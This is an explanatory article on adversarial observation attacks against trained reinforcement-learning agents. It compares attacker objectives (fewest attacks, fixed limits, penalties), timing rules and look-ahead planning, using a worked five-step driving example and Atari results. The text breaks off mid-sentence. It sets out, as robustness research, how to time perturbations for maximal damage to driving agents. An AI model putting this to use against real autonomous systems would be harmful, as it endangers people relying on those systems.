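# Fewest attacks or greatest long-term damage: what adversaries of reinforcement-learning agents optimise

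## Attacks on a trained agent and what the attacker optimises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It receives a numerical reward for its actions and, over many attempts, comes to favour those that led to higher rewards. Engineers use the method for game playing, robots and parts of automated driving. In most current systems, a deep neural network turns what the agent observes into an action. A change to the input that a person would hardly notice can change the network's output, so anyone who can tamper with the agent's camera images or sensor readings can alter its behaviour.

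Since 2017, researchers have built many attacks on trained agents, nearly always in simulation and to measure how robust the agents are. In nearly all of them, the agent under attack, called the victim, has finished learning and its decision rule stays fixed, while the adversary alters only what the victim observes. Some adversaries try to do harm with as few interventions as possible, while others intervene at every opportunity to push the victim's total reward as low as they can. A robustness figure means little unless the reader knows which of these aims the attacker had.

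### The agent and its return

The usual mathematical model of the task is the Markov decision process. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2022) explains its parts using a car that learns to drive. The state $s_t$ describes the surroundings at time step $t$, such as the positions of other cars and the colour of the traffic light. The action $a_t$ is the car's next move, such as braking or turning left. The reward $r_t$ is positive when the move brings the car closer to its destination and negative when the car hits something. A transition rule $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next state. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the car got there.

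The policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the agent's decision rule: it gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards in it,

$$R=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less (with $\gamma=1$ the return is the plain sum). The state value $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ onwards if the agent follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the return to expect if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The state value is simply the average of the action values, weighted by how likely the policy is to take each action: $V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)$.

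Suppose the car approaches a red light with traffic crossing ahead. Braking might have an action value of 50 and accelerating one of −20, so a single mistake reduces the expected return by 70. On an empty, straight road, the two values might be 49 and 50, so a mistake reduces it by only 1. Both figures assume that the policy goes back to driving normally after the mistake, so they don't account for a second error that an adversary causes two steps later.

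### How a false observation leads to a wrong action

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a neural network give a different output. For a network $f$ and an input $x$, the attacker looks for the nearest altered input $x'$ that does this:

$$\min_{x'}\ \lVert x-x'\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\neq f(x).$$

Suppose the car receives such an input at a red light. The adversary has shifted the pixel values of the camera image slightly, and the network outputs "accelerate", but the light is still red and the crossing traffic is still there. The victim draws its action from $\pi(\cdot\mid s_t+\delta_t)$, where $\delta_t$ is the perturbation, while the next state follows from $P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$, which depends on the true state $s_t$. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks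 and Training* that a false observation at some step affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the decision at that step. Even a changed decision may be harmless, as on the empty road. An attack on an agent differs in this way from an attack on an image classifier, for which any wrong label counts as a success.

Three tools for computing $\delta_t$ recur throughout the literature:

- The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, $x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L})$, moving every input value by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the network's loss $\mathcal{L}$.
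- Projected gradient descent repeats smaller steps of this kind and, after each one, pulls the result back inside the permitted size.
- The Carlini-Wagner method searches for the smallest change that produces one particular output of the attacker's choosing.

All three need gradients, so they require white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the victim's network and its parameters. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, and either queries the victim many times or trains a substitute network and hopes that what fools the substitute also fools the original. Schott and colleagues count limited knowledge as black-box, whereas Demontis and colleagues call it gray-box and reserve "black-box" for an attacker who knows nothing about the system. They also acknowledge that white-box access is often unrealistic, but defend it as a worst-case test.

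The attacked agents mostly operate in three kinds of simulation. In Atari video games, the agent sees screen images and chooses from a short list of joystick moves. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, robots learn to walk or run by setting the forces at their joints. TORCS is a car-racing simulator.

### The optimisation problem with an attack limit

An episode of $L$ steps gives the adversary $L$ separate chances to intervene. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, turned the choice among them into an optimisation problem, and much of the later work on sparing attacks starts from it:

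$$\min_{b_1,\dots,b_L,\;\delta_1,\dots,\delta_L} R_1(\bar s_1,\dots,\bar s_L)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \bar s_t=s_t+b_t\delta_t,\qquad b_t\in\{0,1\},\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{L} b_t\le\Gamma .$$

$R_1$ is the return that the victim can expect from the first step on, given the observations $\bar s_t$ that it actually receives. The indicator $b_t$ is 1 if the adversary attacks at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The last condition limits the adversary to at most $\Gamma$ attacks in the episode, with $\Gamma$ much smaller than $L$. The problem as written does not restrict the size of $\delta_t$, but in the experiments Lin and colleagues stop the Carlini-Wagner search once the largest change to any pixel is below 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1.

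This problem can be solved exactly only for very short episodes. Each of the $L$ indicators can take two values, which makes $2^L$ attack patterns, or about $10^{30}$ for an episode of only 100 steps. A limit of $\Gamma=5$ attacks still leaves roughly 79 million patterns, and for each of them the adversary has to find the best perturbations, which have thousands of continuous components (the Atari victims in this study receive four screens of 84 × 84 pixels at a time). A problem with both yes-or-no and continuous unknowns is called a mixed integer programme. The adversary also cannot write down the later observations in advance, because they depend on the victim's earlier actions, which in turn depend on the attacks.

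Lin and colleagues therefore split the joint problem in two. The when-to-attack problem is the choice of the $b_t$, which they make with a timing rule that attacks when the victim strongly prefers one action over another. The how-to-attack problem is the choice of the $\delta_t$, which they use to push the victim towards the action it likes least. Each half takes little computation at run time, but the timing rule picks a step without checking whether any small perturbation can produce the desired mistake there. It also considers each step separately, so it cannot find two attacks that have a large effect only when combined.

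### Four versions of the aim

The problem with limit $\Gamma$ is one of four in the literature. They are easiest to compare by damage, the victim's return without attack minus its return under attack. Because the victim's policy is fixed, its return without attack is constant, so maximising damage is the same as minimising the return under attack.

| Version | What the attacker solves | What the attacker fixes beforehand |
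|---|---|---|
| Fewest attacks | minimise $\sum_t b_t$ subject to damage $\ge d$ | the required damage $d$ |
| Fixed attack limit | maximise damage subject to $\sum_t b_t\le\Gamma$ | the limit $\Gamma$ |
| Every step open | maximise damage subject to $\lVert\delta_t\rVert\le\varepsilon$ at each step | the perturbation size $\varepsilon$ only |
| Price per attack | maximise damage $-\,\lambda\sum_t b_t$ | the price $\lambda$ |

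In practice, all four rows bound the perturbation size, but only the every-step version has no other limit. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the attacker minimises the victim's expected cumulative reward, and the only restriction is that the Euclidean length of each perturbation stay within $\varepsilon$. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making*, a 2022 conference tutorial by Radanović, Singla and colleagues, includes the version with a penalty per attack. It treats the adversary as a reinforcement-learning agent whose reward at each step is $-r_t$ if interventions carry no penalty. If they do, the reward is $-r_t-\lambda$ at every step where the adversary alters the observation.

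An attacker may be unable to minimise the number of attacks and maximise the damage at once, because a larger budget may allow more damage. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes this point about a neighbouring problem, in which the attacker falsifies rewards while the agent is still learning. The attacker therefore has to fix one quantity and optimise the other. *Sampling Attacks on Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which also covers training-time attacks, distinguishes two kinds of budget. A volume constraint limits how much of the data the attacker may change, and a magnitude constraint limits the size of each change. For attacks on a trained agent, $\Gamma$ corresponds to the volume constraint and $\varepsilon$ to the magnitude constraint.

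All four versions can be stated in terms of $D(k)$, the greatest damage an adversary can do with at most $k$ attacks for a given $\varepsilon$. $D(k)$ never falls as $k$ grows, since the adversary may leave an attack unused. In the fewest-attacks version, the adversary seeks the smallest $k$ for which $D(k) \ge d$. The greatest damage is $D(\Gamma)$ in the fixed-limit version and $D(L)$ in the every-step version. When each attack carries a penalty $\lambda$, the adversary chooses the $k$ that maximises $D(k)-\lambda k$.

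The last choice, a penalty per attack, behaves differently from the others when attacks work only in combination. Suppose one attack does damage of 1, two attacks do 2, and three together cause a crash that does 10. The adversary makes all three attacks if the penalty is below 3⅓ and none if it is above. No penalty leads to one or two attacks, although a limit of $\Gamma=1$ or $\Gamma=2$ would. A researcher who trains an adversary at several penalties may therefore get no results for some numbers of attacks, and these gaps occur where the damage jumps.

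Some studies are hard to assign to one version. Lin and colleagues formulate an optimisation problem that fixes the number of attacks and minimises the return. In their introduction, however, they say the aim is to cut the reward with as few adversarial examples as possible. Their main result is the lowest attack rate (the share of time steps attacked) at which the victim does as badly as when attacked at every step, about 25% on average. This is a fewest-attacks result, with the required damage set by the every-step attack. The experiments also do not use $\Gamma$ itself; the attacker varies a threshold in the timing rule, which determines the number of attacks.

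### How many attacks, and how far ahead

All four versions concern what the attacker counts and what it maximises, not how far ahead it looks. A short-sighted attacker judges each step alone, while a planning attacker judges an intervention by the states and rewards that follow. People tend to confuse what an attacker optimises with how far ahead it looks, probably because the best-known attack that uses few interventions times them with a step-by-step rule, while the best-known attacks on total reward come from trained adversaries that plan.

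The clearest separation of the two is in Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their attacks alter the victim's actions on the way to the motors and leave its observations alone, but the logic carries over. The myopic attack chooses one perturbation at a time,

$$\min_{\lVert\delta_t\rVert_p\,\le\, b}\ \bigl[\,r(s_t,\,a_t+\delta_t)+G_{t+1}\,\bigr],$$

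where $r(s,a)$ is the reward for a single step, $b$ the largest change allowed to one action, and $G_{t+1}$ the sum of all rewards from step $t+1$ to the end of the episode if the attacker leaves the later actions alone. The look-ahead attack chooses a whole sequence over the next $H$ steps,

$$\min_{\delta_t,\dots,\delta_{t+H}}\ \Bigl[\,\sum_{k=0}^{H} r(s_{t+k},\,a_{t+k}+\delta_{t+k})+G_{t+H+1}\,\Bigr],$$

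with a single budget $B$ for the total size of the sequence. To do so it runs a copy of the victim and of the environment forward, computes a perturbation for each simulated step, and shares out the budget among them. It then applies only the first perturbation and plans again with whatever budget is left. For the same total budget, the look-ahead attack lowered the victim's reward considerably more.

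I would be wrong to credit all of that gain to foresight.

The look-ahead attacker can also save budget at one step and use it at another, which the myopic attacker cannot, and the comparison does not separate the two advantages. The myopic attacker still takes some account of where its perturbation leads, because the sum in the first formula includes later rewards, but it leaves out its own later interventions, as an action value does.

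Neither of these attackers faces a limit on the number of steps. The pooled budget $B$ limits the total change, which the attacker may concentrate on a few steps or spread over many. An attack can be frequent or infrequent whether or not it is far-sighted. Applying the fast gradient sign method to every observation is frequent but short-sighted, because each perturbation is computed independently of the rest. A trained adversary that perturbs every step is both frequent and far-sighted. The timing rule of Lin and colleagues produces infrequent, short-sighted attacks.

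An attack can also be both rare and far-sighted. Schott and colleagues mention two examples. The critical point attack predicts future states of the environment to find the moments worth attacking, and in the antagonist attack a trained adversary chooses when to attack. The original problem with limit $\Gamma$ also belongs in this group in principle, because it minimises the return of the whole episode over all the attacks jointly. An exact solution would therefore plan as far ahead as the episode lasts, but the shortcut used to solve the problem makes the attack short-sighted.

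### How the surveys sort these aims

None of the main surveys classifies attacks by the four versions above. Schott and colleagues sort attacks on observations by two objectives. "Deviate policy" covers attacks that push the victim's output as far as possible from its normal output, or towards a policy the attacker has chosen. "Minimise reward" covers attacks that aim to lower the expected return with perturbations smaller than $\varepsilon$. The gradient methods fall under "deviate policy", and any loss of reward is a by-product. The survey covers timing separately, under "strategies" alongside stealth, as something an attacker can add to an existing method.

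Demontis and colleagues list two goals for attacks that alter a trained agent's inputs: minimising the return, or making the environment reach a target state. They separately record whether an attack is "sequential", meaning that it depends on the current or earlier states, which comes close to the question of foresight. Their scheme does not record the number of steps attacked. The more recent survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divides attacks mainly by the part of the system under attack: state, action, reward or model. It notes that an attack may take several steps to show its effect, and it reports a scheme by You and colleagues with three classes: untargeted attacks at all times, untargeted attacks at selected times, and targeted attacks. The first two classes differ in frequency and the third differs in aim, so a targeted attack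 at selected times has no obvious place.

The tutorial by Radanović and colleagues comes closest to distinguishing frequency from foresight, because it lists "only perturbing at critical points" and long-term planning as separate items. But it puts both under the adversary's cost, as though planning were mainly a way to make fewer attacks. For an adversary that can attack at every step without penalty, planning only increases the damage. Lee and colleagues sort earlier work by whether the attack takes the agent's dynamics into account. They answer yes for Lin and colleagues' timing rule, which they put in the same row as a second attack from the same paper that does predict future states. The timing rule makes no such prediction. It depends on the victim's preferences in the current state, and any foresight in it comes from what the victim learned in training.

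## The two objectives on a five-step example

How much an adversary loses by judging each step alone depends on the task. The task below is small enough that we can solve it by hand and calculate the loss exactly. It is a constructed example with round numbers, not a published experiment.

A vehicle drives along a main road for five steps and earns 2 at each, so its undiscounted return without attack is 10. The adversary can falsify the observation at any step, which always makes the vehicle take a wrong action. On the main road the vehicle can stall, which earns 0 instead of 2. At step 4 it can also swerve, which earns −3. After either mistake it drives on as before.

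At step 2 there is one more possible wrong action, turning off onto a side road. The vehicle still earns 2 at that step, but on the side road it earns 0 at steps 3, 4 and 5. Wrong actions at all three steps cause a crash with a reward of −20. If the adversary skips even one of these steps, the victim corrects its course and avoids the crash.

### Three measures of what an attack is worth

An adversary with only a few attacks needs some estimate of what each one is worth. The simplest is the reward lost at once, $r(s,\pi(s))-\min_a r(s,a)$, where $\pi(s)$ is the action that the victim would take if left alone. The action-value gap, $V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$, also counts the rewards lost later, on the assumption that the victim follows its own policy after the mistake. The two measures disagree most about turning off:

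| Wrong action | Reward lost at once | Action-value gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stall, any main-road step | 2 | 2 |
| Turn off, step 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Swerve, step 4 | 5 | 5 |
| First or second wrong action on the side road | 0 | 0 |
| Third successive wrong action on the side road | 20 | 20 |

At step 2 the vehicle can still expect a total reward of 8. If it turns off, it gets 2 for that step and nothing afterwards, so the gap is 6. The swerve replaces a reward of 2 with −3 and changes nothing at step 5, so both measures give 5.

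The third measure also takes account of the attacks still to come. Let $W_k(s)$ be the lowest return from state $s$ onwards that an adversary with $k$ attacks left can bring about. At each step it either leaves the victim alone and keeps all $k$ attacks, or causes the best wrong action and keeps $k-1$:

$$W_k(s)=\min\Bigl\{\,r(s,\pi(s))+W_k(s'),\;\; \min_a\bigl[\,r(s,a)+W_{k-1}(s'_a)\,\bigr]\Bigr\},\qquad W_0=V.$$

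Here $s'$ is the state that follows the victim's own action, and $s'_a$ is the state that follows the wrong action $a$. After step 5, $W_k$ is 0 for every $k$. If chance influences the next state, the expected value of $W$ replaces $W$ on the right-hand side.

This is an ordinary case of dynamic programming. The general algorithm in Bertsekas's *Lecture Slides on Dynamic Programming* (2009) computes the best result from every state at the final step, uses those results to do the same for the step before, and continues back to the start.

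Each measure gives a different adversary. The first adversary ranks the five steps by the immediate loss of reward and attacks the highest-ranked steps. It can rank them in advance because stalling and swerving never take the vehicle off the main road. The second attacks whenever the action-value gap exceeds a threshold and it has attacks left, but never where the gap is zero. The results below use the best threshold for each limit on the number of attacks. The third follows the recursion.

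| Attacks allowed | Reward lost at once | Action-value gap | Exact plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | 2 | −16 |
| 5 | −3 | 2 | −18 |

The entries are the victim's returns, so lower is better for the adversary.

### Why the order changes

With one attack, the action-value gap is exactly the loss in return, because the adversary cannot interfere again after the wrong action. In the recursion, $W_0=V$ makes the attacking branch of $W_1$ equal to $\min_a Q(s,a)$. The adversary therefore turns the vehicle off at step 2, which leaves a return of 4. Turning off does not lower the immediate reward, so an adversary that considers only that reward chooses the swerve, which leaves a return of 5.

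The best second attack is a stall at step 1, before the vehicle turns onto the side road, where there is no reward left to take away. A threshold just below 2 produces exactly this pair of attacks, for a return of 2. The other adversary adds a stall to its swerve and reduces the return to 3.

At three attacks the order reverses, and the best set does not include turning the vehicle off, which is the best single attack. Turning off has a gap of 6 because the vehicle loses the reward of 2 it would have earned at each of steps 3, 4 and 5. An adversary with three attacks can take those rewards by attacking those steps directly, and at step 4 it can take 5 instead of 2. A swerve and two stalls do damage of 9, but an adversary that has turned the vehicle off can add only the stall at step 1, for a total of 8.

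A fixed threshold cannot express this, since any threshold that allows the swerve, which has a gap of 5, also allows the turn-off. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses such a threshold. Its attacker has a budget for the total size of its perturbations and, to save some of it for later steps, considers only actions whose value is lower than the best action's by a set amount.

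*Learning to Attack* (2026) describes a more flexible rule, in which the threshold depends on the remaining budget and time. The rule is for a contextual bandit, where an action earns a reward but does not determine the next situation. On the five-step road, such a threshold could reproduce the three-attack plan if it rose above 6 at step 2 for an adversary with two attacks left. However, the adversary would first have to solve the recursion to know that the threshold should be that high.

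With four attacks, the exact plan makes no attack at step 1, turns the vehicle off at step 2 and uses the other three attacks to cause the crash. The return is 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 − 20 = −16. The action-value adversary also turns the vehicle off, but then stops attacking. The next wrong action has a gap of zero because the victim would recover if left alone afterwards. The gap rises to 20 only after two successive mistakes, and this adversary never reaches that point.

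With five attacks, the first and third adversaries both attack every step, so the difference between −3 and −18 has nothing to do with timing. It comes entirely from the choice of wrong action at step 2, where one stalls the vehicle and the other turns it off. (An action-value adversary that also attacked at gaps of zero would reach −18 too, but by accident. With four attacks it would waste one at step 1 and miss the crash.)

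### Fewest attacks for a required damage

The same results also give the fewest attacks each adversary needs to bring the return down to a target. For a return of 4 or less, the exact plan and the action-value adversary each need one attack, and the adversary that ranks immediate losses needs two. For a return of −10 or less, the exact plan needs four attacks, and the other two adversaries fail however many they make.

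A count of attacks can also hide a large difference in damage. The exact plan and the adversary that ranks immediate losses both need four attacks to make the return negative, but the exact plan lowers it to −16 and the other adversary only to −1. The two would look equally strong in a study that reported only the count. If each were allowed a single attack, their returns would differ by one point, with 4 for the exact plan and 5 for the other adversary.

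### Attacks left as part of the state

The best move at step 2 depends on how many attacks remain. The recursion gives the lowest return that the adversary can reach over steps 2 to 5 if it turns the vehicle off and if it keeps it on the main road:

| Attacks left at step 2 | Turn off | Stay on the main road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | −18 | −3 |

The vehicle's position, speed, view and action values are the same in all four rows. An adversary that sees only what the victim sees has to make the same choice in each row, so it will be wrong in at least two of them.

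Dynamic programming relies on what Bertsekas calls the principle of optimality, which says that the remainder of an optimal plan is itself optimal from the state it has reached. For Bertsekas, the state must contain everything from the past that matters for later decisions. Here, the best choice later depends on the attacks already made, so a state that leaves them out is incomplete. The usual remedy is state augmentation, which here means adding the number of attacks left to the state. The example has ten situations, five on the main road and five on the side road, counting separately those where the crash is still possible and those where it is not. With zero to five attacks left, the adversary has at most 60 values to compute.

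General results support the same approach. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) prove that the attacker's problem against a fixed victim is itself a Markov decision process. If the attacker knows the environment and the victim's policy, standard planning methods find an optimal attack in time polynomial in the size of the environment and the policy. The manipulations permitted to their attacker depend only on the current step, so a limit on the number of attacks per episode can be expressed only if the state also includes the number of attacks left.

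McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that must stay within a budget at every point in an episode. They prove that policies without a record of past costs can be arbitrarily far from optimal, even in a problem with one state, two actions and two steps. Without that record, an agent must either be too cautious or risk exceeding the budget. Adding the running total of costs to the state turns the problem into an unconstrained one.

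In general the enlarged problem is still hard, because it includes the knapsack problem of packing items of different weights and values into a limited space. A limit on the number of attacks is much easier to handle, because each attack adds 1 to the running total. The total then takes at most $\Gamma+1$ values, so a limit of five multiplies the number of states by at most six. The main obstacle is then the original number of states, since no table can hold every possible screen of an Atari game. For such tasks the adversary has to learn an approximation to $W_k$.

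In *Less is More*, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) attack a driving agent with an adversary that receives the victim's observation, the action the victim would take if unattacked, and the number of attacks left. In training, they also end each episode as soon as the adversary has used its last attack, to keep long stretches without attacks from dominating the data. In the recursion, this replaces $W_0=V$ with $W_0=0$. The adversary is rewarded only for a collision, so the cut loses nothing if the collision comes in the same step as the last attack, but a collision a few steps later would go uncredited. On the five-step road, an adversary trained with such a cut could not learn the value of a single turn-off, since all of the damage comes after the attack.

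A limit on the number of attacks can also make the best plan harder to discover. Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, argue that such a limit restricts what an adversary can explore and makes its training unstable. In our example, suppose an untrained adversary attacks each step with probability one half and, when it attacks at step 2, chooses at random between stalling and turning off. Without a limit, it causes the crash in one episode out of 32. With a limit of four, it does so in one out of 64, because an attack at step 1 leaves too few to cause the crash.

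Every attack works in the constructed example, which unrealistically favours the adversary. Bertsekas notes that in a deterministic problem, a plan fixed in advance does as well as one that reacts to events. The adversary could therefore choose its four attacks before the vehicle starts. Real perturbations sometimes fail, and Fan and colleagues give this as the reason their driving adversary needs to base later attacks on the outcome of earlier ones. If each attack succeeded nine times out of ten, the four-attack plan would reach the crash in only about 66% of episodes. An adversary whose turn-off failed would do better to go back to stalling and swerving.

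### A hard limit, an average limit and a penalty

The exact plan does damage of 6 with one attack, 8 with two, 9 with three, 26 with four and 28 with five. If each attack carries a penalty and the number of attacks is not limited, the adversary makes five attacks when the penalty is below 2, four when it is between 2 and 6.5, and none when it is above 6.5, so it never makes one, two or three.

The reason is that successive attacks add 6, 2, 1, 17 and 2 to the damage. If these additions never increased, the damage would be a concave function of the number of attacks, and a suitable penalty could produce any number of attacks (with ties where two additions are equal). But the fourth attack adds 17, after the third added only 1. A single attack comes close to being chosen. At a penalty of 6.5 per attack, the adversary's net gain is zero with four attacks and −0.5 with one.

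The problem does not appear with the adversary that ranks immediate losses. Its damages for one to five attacks are 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13, a concave sequence, and a penalty between 2 and 5 makes it attack once. If a researcher calibrated the penalty on this adversary and then trained one that plans, the number of attacks would jump from one to four at the same penalty.

Penalties come from the theory of constrained Markov decision processes, in which an agent maximises its return subject to a bound on some cost. The bound usually applies to the average cost over many episodes, not to each episode. Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, uses a Lagrangian method, which replaces the bound with a penalty on the cost. The best policy may be random. When it is, backward calculation cannot find it but a linear programme can, according to *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm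 for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020). The programme's unknowns are the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state at each step.

If the adversary on the five-step road is limited to an average of one attack per episode, it can attack four times in one episode out of four, chosen at random, and not at all in the others. Its average damage is then a quarter of 26, or 6.5, which is more than the 6 it can do with one attack in every episode. With an average limit of three, it can attack four times in three episodes out of four and do average damage of 19.5, whereas a hard limit of three allows only 9. Both strategies are optimal under a penalty of 6.5 per attack, because the adversary is then indifferent between four attacks and none. A penalty can therefore enforce an average limit if the adversary may randomise, but it cannot enforce a hard limit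 of one, two or three.

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) raises the same concern about agents with spending limits, which can meet a bound on expected cost and still exceed their limits in many individual cases. In the second gamble, three quarters of the episodes exceed the limit of three. Letting the budget change during the episode, as *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019) does, is not enough, because that method also constrains the expected cost.

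Under a hard limit, the adversary gains nothing by randomising. McMahan and Zhu prove that for every random policy within the budget, some deterministic policy within the budget does at least as well. They also prove that the best achievable value can jump when the budget changes slightly. On the five-step road, for example, raising the limit from three attacks to four lowers the return from 1 to −16.

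Experiments often report the average number of attacks per episode. Two adversaries with the same average are comparable only if they faced the same kind of limit. Otherwise, one may have saved its attacks so that it could use four in the few episodes where three would not have been enough.

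## Attacking when the agent strongly prefers one action

Researchers proposed the first timing rules in response to a cruder attack, which altered every frame the victim saw. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used the fast gradient sign method to attack agents this way in four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with three algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the action value of each joystick move and takes the move with the highest estimate. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) train a policy network, which outputs a probability for each move.

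Changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, often cut the return by half or more. That limit is about a quarter of one grey level in an 8-bit image, so saving the altered frame in that format would erase the change. The adversary therefore has to alter the image later, just before it enters the network. The damage was greater when the adversary could concentrate the same total change on a few pixels. In one Pong frame, the best such perturbation added a false ball below the real one.

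Attacking a DQN required an extra step. A DQN takes the action with the highest value, so a tiny change to the image usually doesn't change its choice, and the gradient that the attack relies on is zero. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the action values into probabilities with the softmax function, but only to compute the perturbation.

### Fixed intervals and value estimates

Kos and Song (2017), working independently at about the same time, tested in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* whether an adversary could leave most frames unaltered. They attacked an A3C agent playing Pong with perturbations of size 0.001. Perturbing only every tenth frame did little harm. Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine frames in between worked as well as a full attack. Reuse saves computation, but the adversary still alters every observation, so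 this would count as attacking at every step under a limit on the number of attacks.

The third method perturbed a frame only if the victim's own estimate of the state value was above 1.4. The aim was to interfere when the agent was close to scoring. This took about 120 perturbations per episode, compared with about 125 for the attack on every tenth frame, and was much more effective. Since the number of perturbations was nearly equal, the improvement must come from the choice of frames. However, the evidence comes from only one algorithm on one game.

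A high state value means that the victim is doing well, but its next action may not matter much. In Pong, once a winning shot has left the paddle, the value is high and the next few moves hardly matter. On the five-step road from the previous section, the state value is highest at step 1. An adversary that uses its only attack where the value is highest would therefore stall the vehicle at step 1 and do damage of 2, whereas turning it off the road at step 2 would do 6.

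*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) uses the opposite rule and attacks when the value estimate is below a threshold, for example when a running robot is about to fall. Each rule is plausible for its own task, because the adversary prevents a gain in Pong and helps cause a loss with the robot. Neither rule compares the victim's available actions.

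### The preference function

Lin and colleagues do compare them. For a victim with a policy network, their preference function is the difference between the highest and the lowest action probability,

$$c(s_t)=\max_a \pi(a\mid s_t)-\min_a \pi(a\mid s_t).$$

It is 0 when all actions are equally likely and close to 1 when the policy puts nearly all its probability on one of them. The reasoning is that a well-trained policy has no reason to favour an action unless the others would cost it reward. The strategically-timed attack then works as follows at each step:

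1. The adversary computes $c(s_t)$ from the true observation.
2. If $c(s_t)$ is below a threshold $\beta$, it passes the observation on unchanged.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action that the victim likes least as its target and searches with the Carlini-Wagner method for a small perturbation that makes this the victim's preferred action.
4. The victim receives the altered observation and acts on it.

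In Lin and colleagues' Pong example, the ball is far from the paddle at step 25 and the victim only weakly prefers one action. A perturbation at that step does not affect the reward. At step 84 the ball is close and the victim strongly prefers to move up. A perturbation makes it move down and miss the ball.

A DQN has no action probabilities, so the attack borrows the softmax conversion:

$$c(s_t)=\max_a p_a-\min_a p_a,\qquad p_a=\frac{e^{Q(s_t,a)/T}}{\sum_{k}e^{Q(s_t,k)/T}}.$$

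The temperature $T$ determines how sharply the probabilities respond to differences in value. Lin and colleagues set it to 1.

### What the softmax does to the threshold

With only two actions whose values differ by $g$, the formula simplifies to

$$c=\frac{e^{g/T}-1}{e^{g/T}+1}=\tanh\!\left(\frac{g}{2T}\right).$$

| Action-value gap $g$ | $c$ at $T=1$ | $c$ at $T=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
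| 2 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.29 |

The gaps of 2, 5 and 6 are those of the stall, the swerve and the turn-off on the five-step road. At $T=1$, a threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a gap of about 2.9 and separates the stall from the two worse mistakes. To attack at a gap of 6 but not at 5, the adversary needs a threshold between 0.987 and 0.995, a range that a researcher trying thresholds at intervals of 0.05 would miss. At $T=10$, any threshold from 0.25 to 0.29 separates the same two gaps.

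The threshold also depends on the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward in a game by ten, the best action in each state stays the same, but a gap of 0.2 becomes 2 and $c$ rises from 0.10 to 0.76. A threshold that works in one game therefore can't be relied on in another.

With two actions, $c$ at least ranks states by the gap between their best and worst action values, but with three it may not. Suppose the action values are 5, 5 and 0 in one state and 2, 0 and 0 in another. The worst action is worth 5 less than the best in the first state and 2 less in the second, yet $c$ is about 0.49 in the first and 0.68 in the second, because the two equally good actions in the first state share the probability. With a threshold of 0.6, the adversary attacks only in the second state, where it has less to gain.

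This happens in Pong. Kos and Song checked its six actions by hand and found only three distinct effects: up, down and no movement. If a DQN correctly gives the same value to two actions that both move the paddle up, neither can get more than half of the probability, so $c$ cannot exceed 0.5 however much depends on moving up. Learned values are rarely exactly equal, but nearly equal values have almost the same effect.

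A policy network has the reverse problem, because its probabilities don't show how much better the preferred action is. On an empty road, a perfectly trained policy could always choose accelerating over braking, making $c$ equal to 1, even if the advantage were only 1 in a return of 50. Its ranking of bad actions is also less informative, since several may have probabilities so close to zero that their order is nearly accidental. The adversary still targets the lowest-ranked action.

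### The Atari results

Lin and colleagues tested the attack on DQN and A3C agents in Ms. Pacman, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. It matched the every-step attack at an attack rate that averaged 25% across these tests.

So three quarters of the perturbations in the every-step attack were unnecessary, but that still leaves 250 attacks in an episode of 1,000 steps. The experiment also has no comparison with attacks at randomly chosen steps at the same rate, so it does not show how much of the reduction is due to the preference function. Returns in some games also have a floor. A Pong match ends when one side has 21 points, so a victim that already loses every point at an attack rate of 25% cannot do worse at 100%. The comparison by Kos and Song is smaller but better controlled, because they held the number of attacks nearly constant.

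A strong preference may also be harder to overturn. In a DQN, the adversary has to close the whole gap $g$ between two action values. If the network responds roughly linearly to small changes, it needs a perturbation of size

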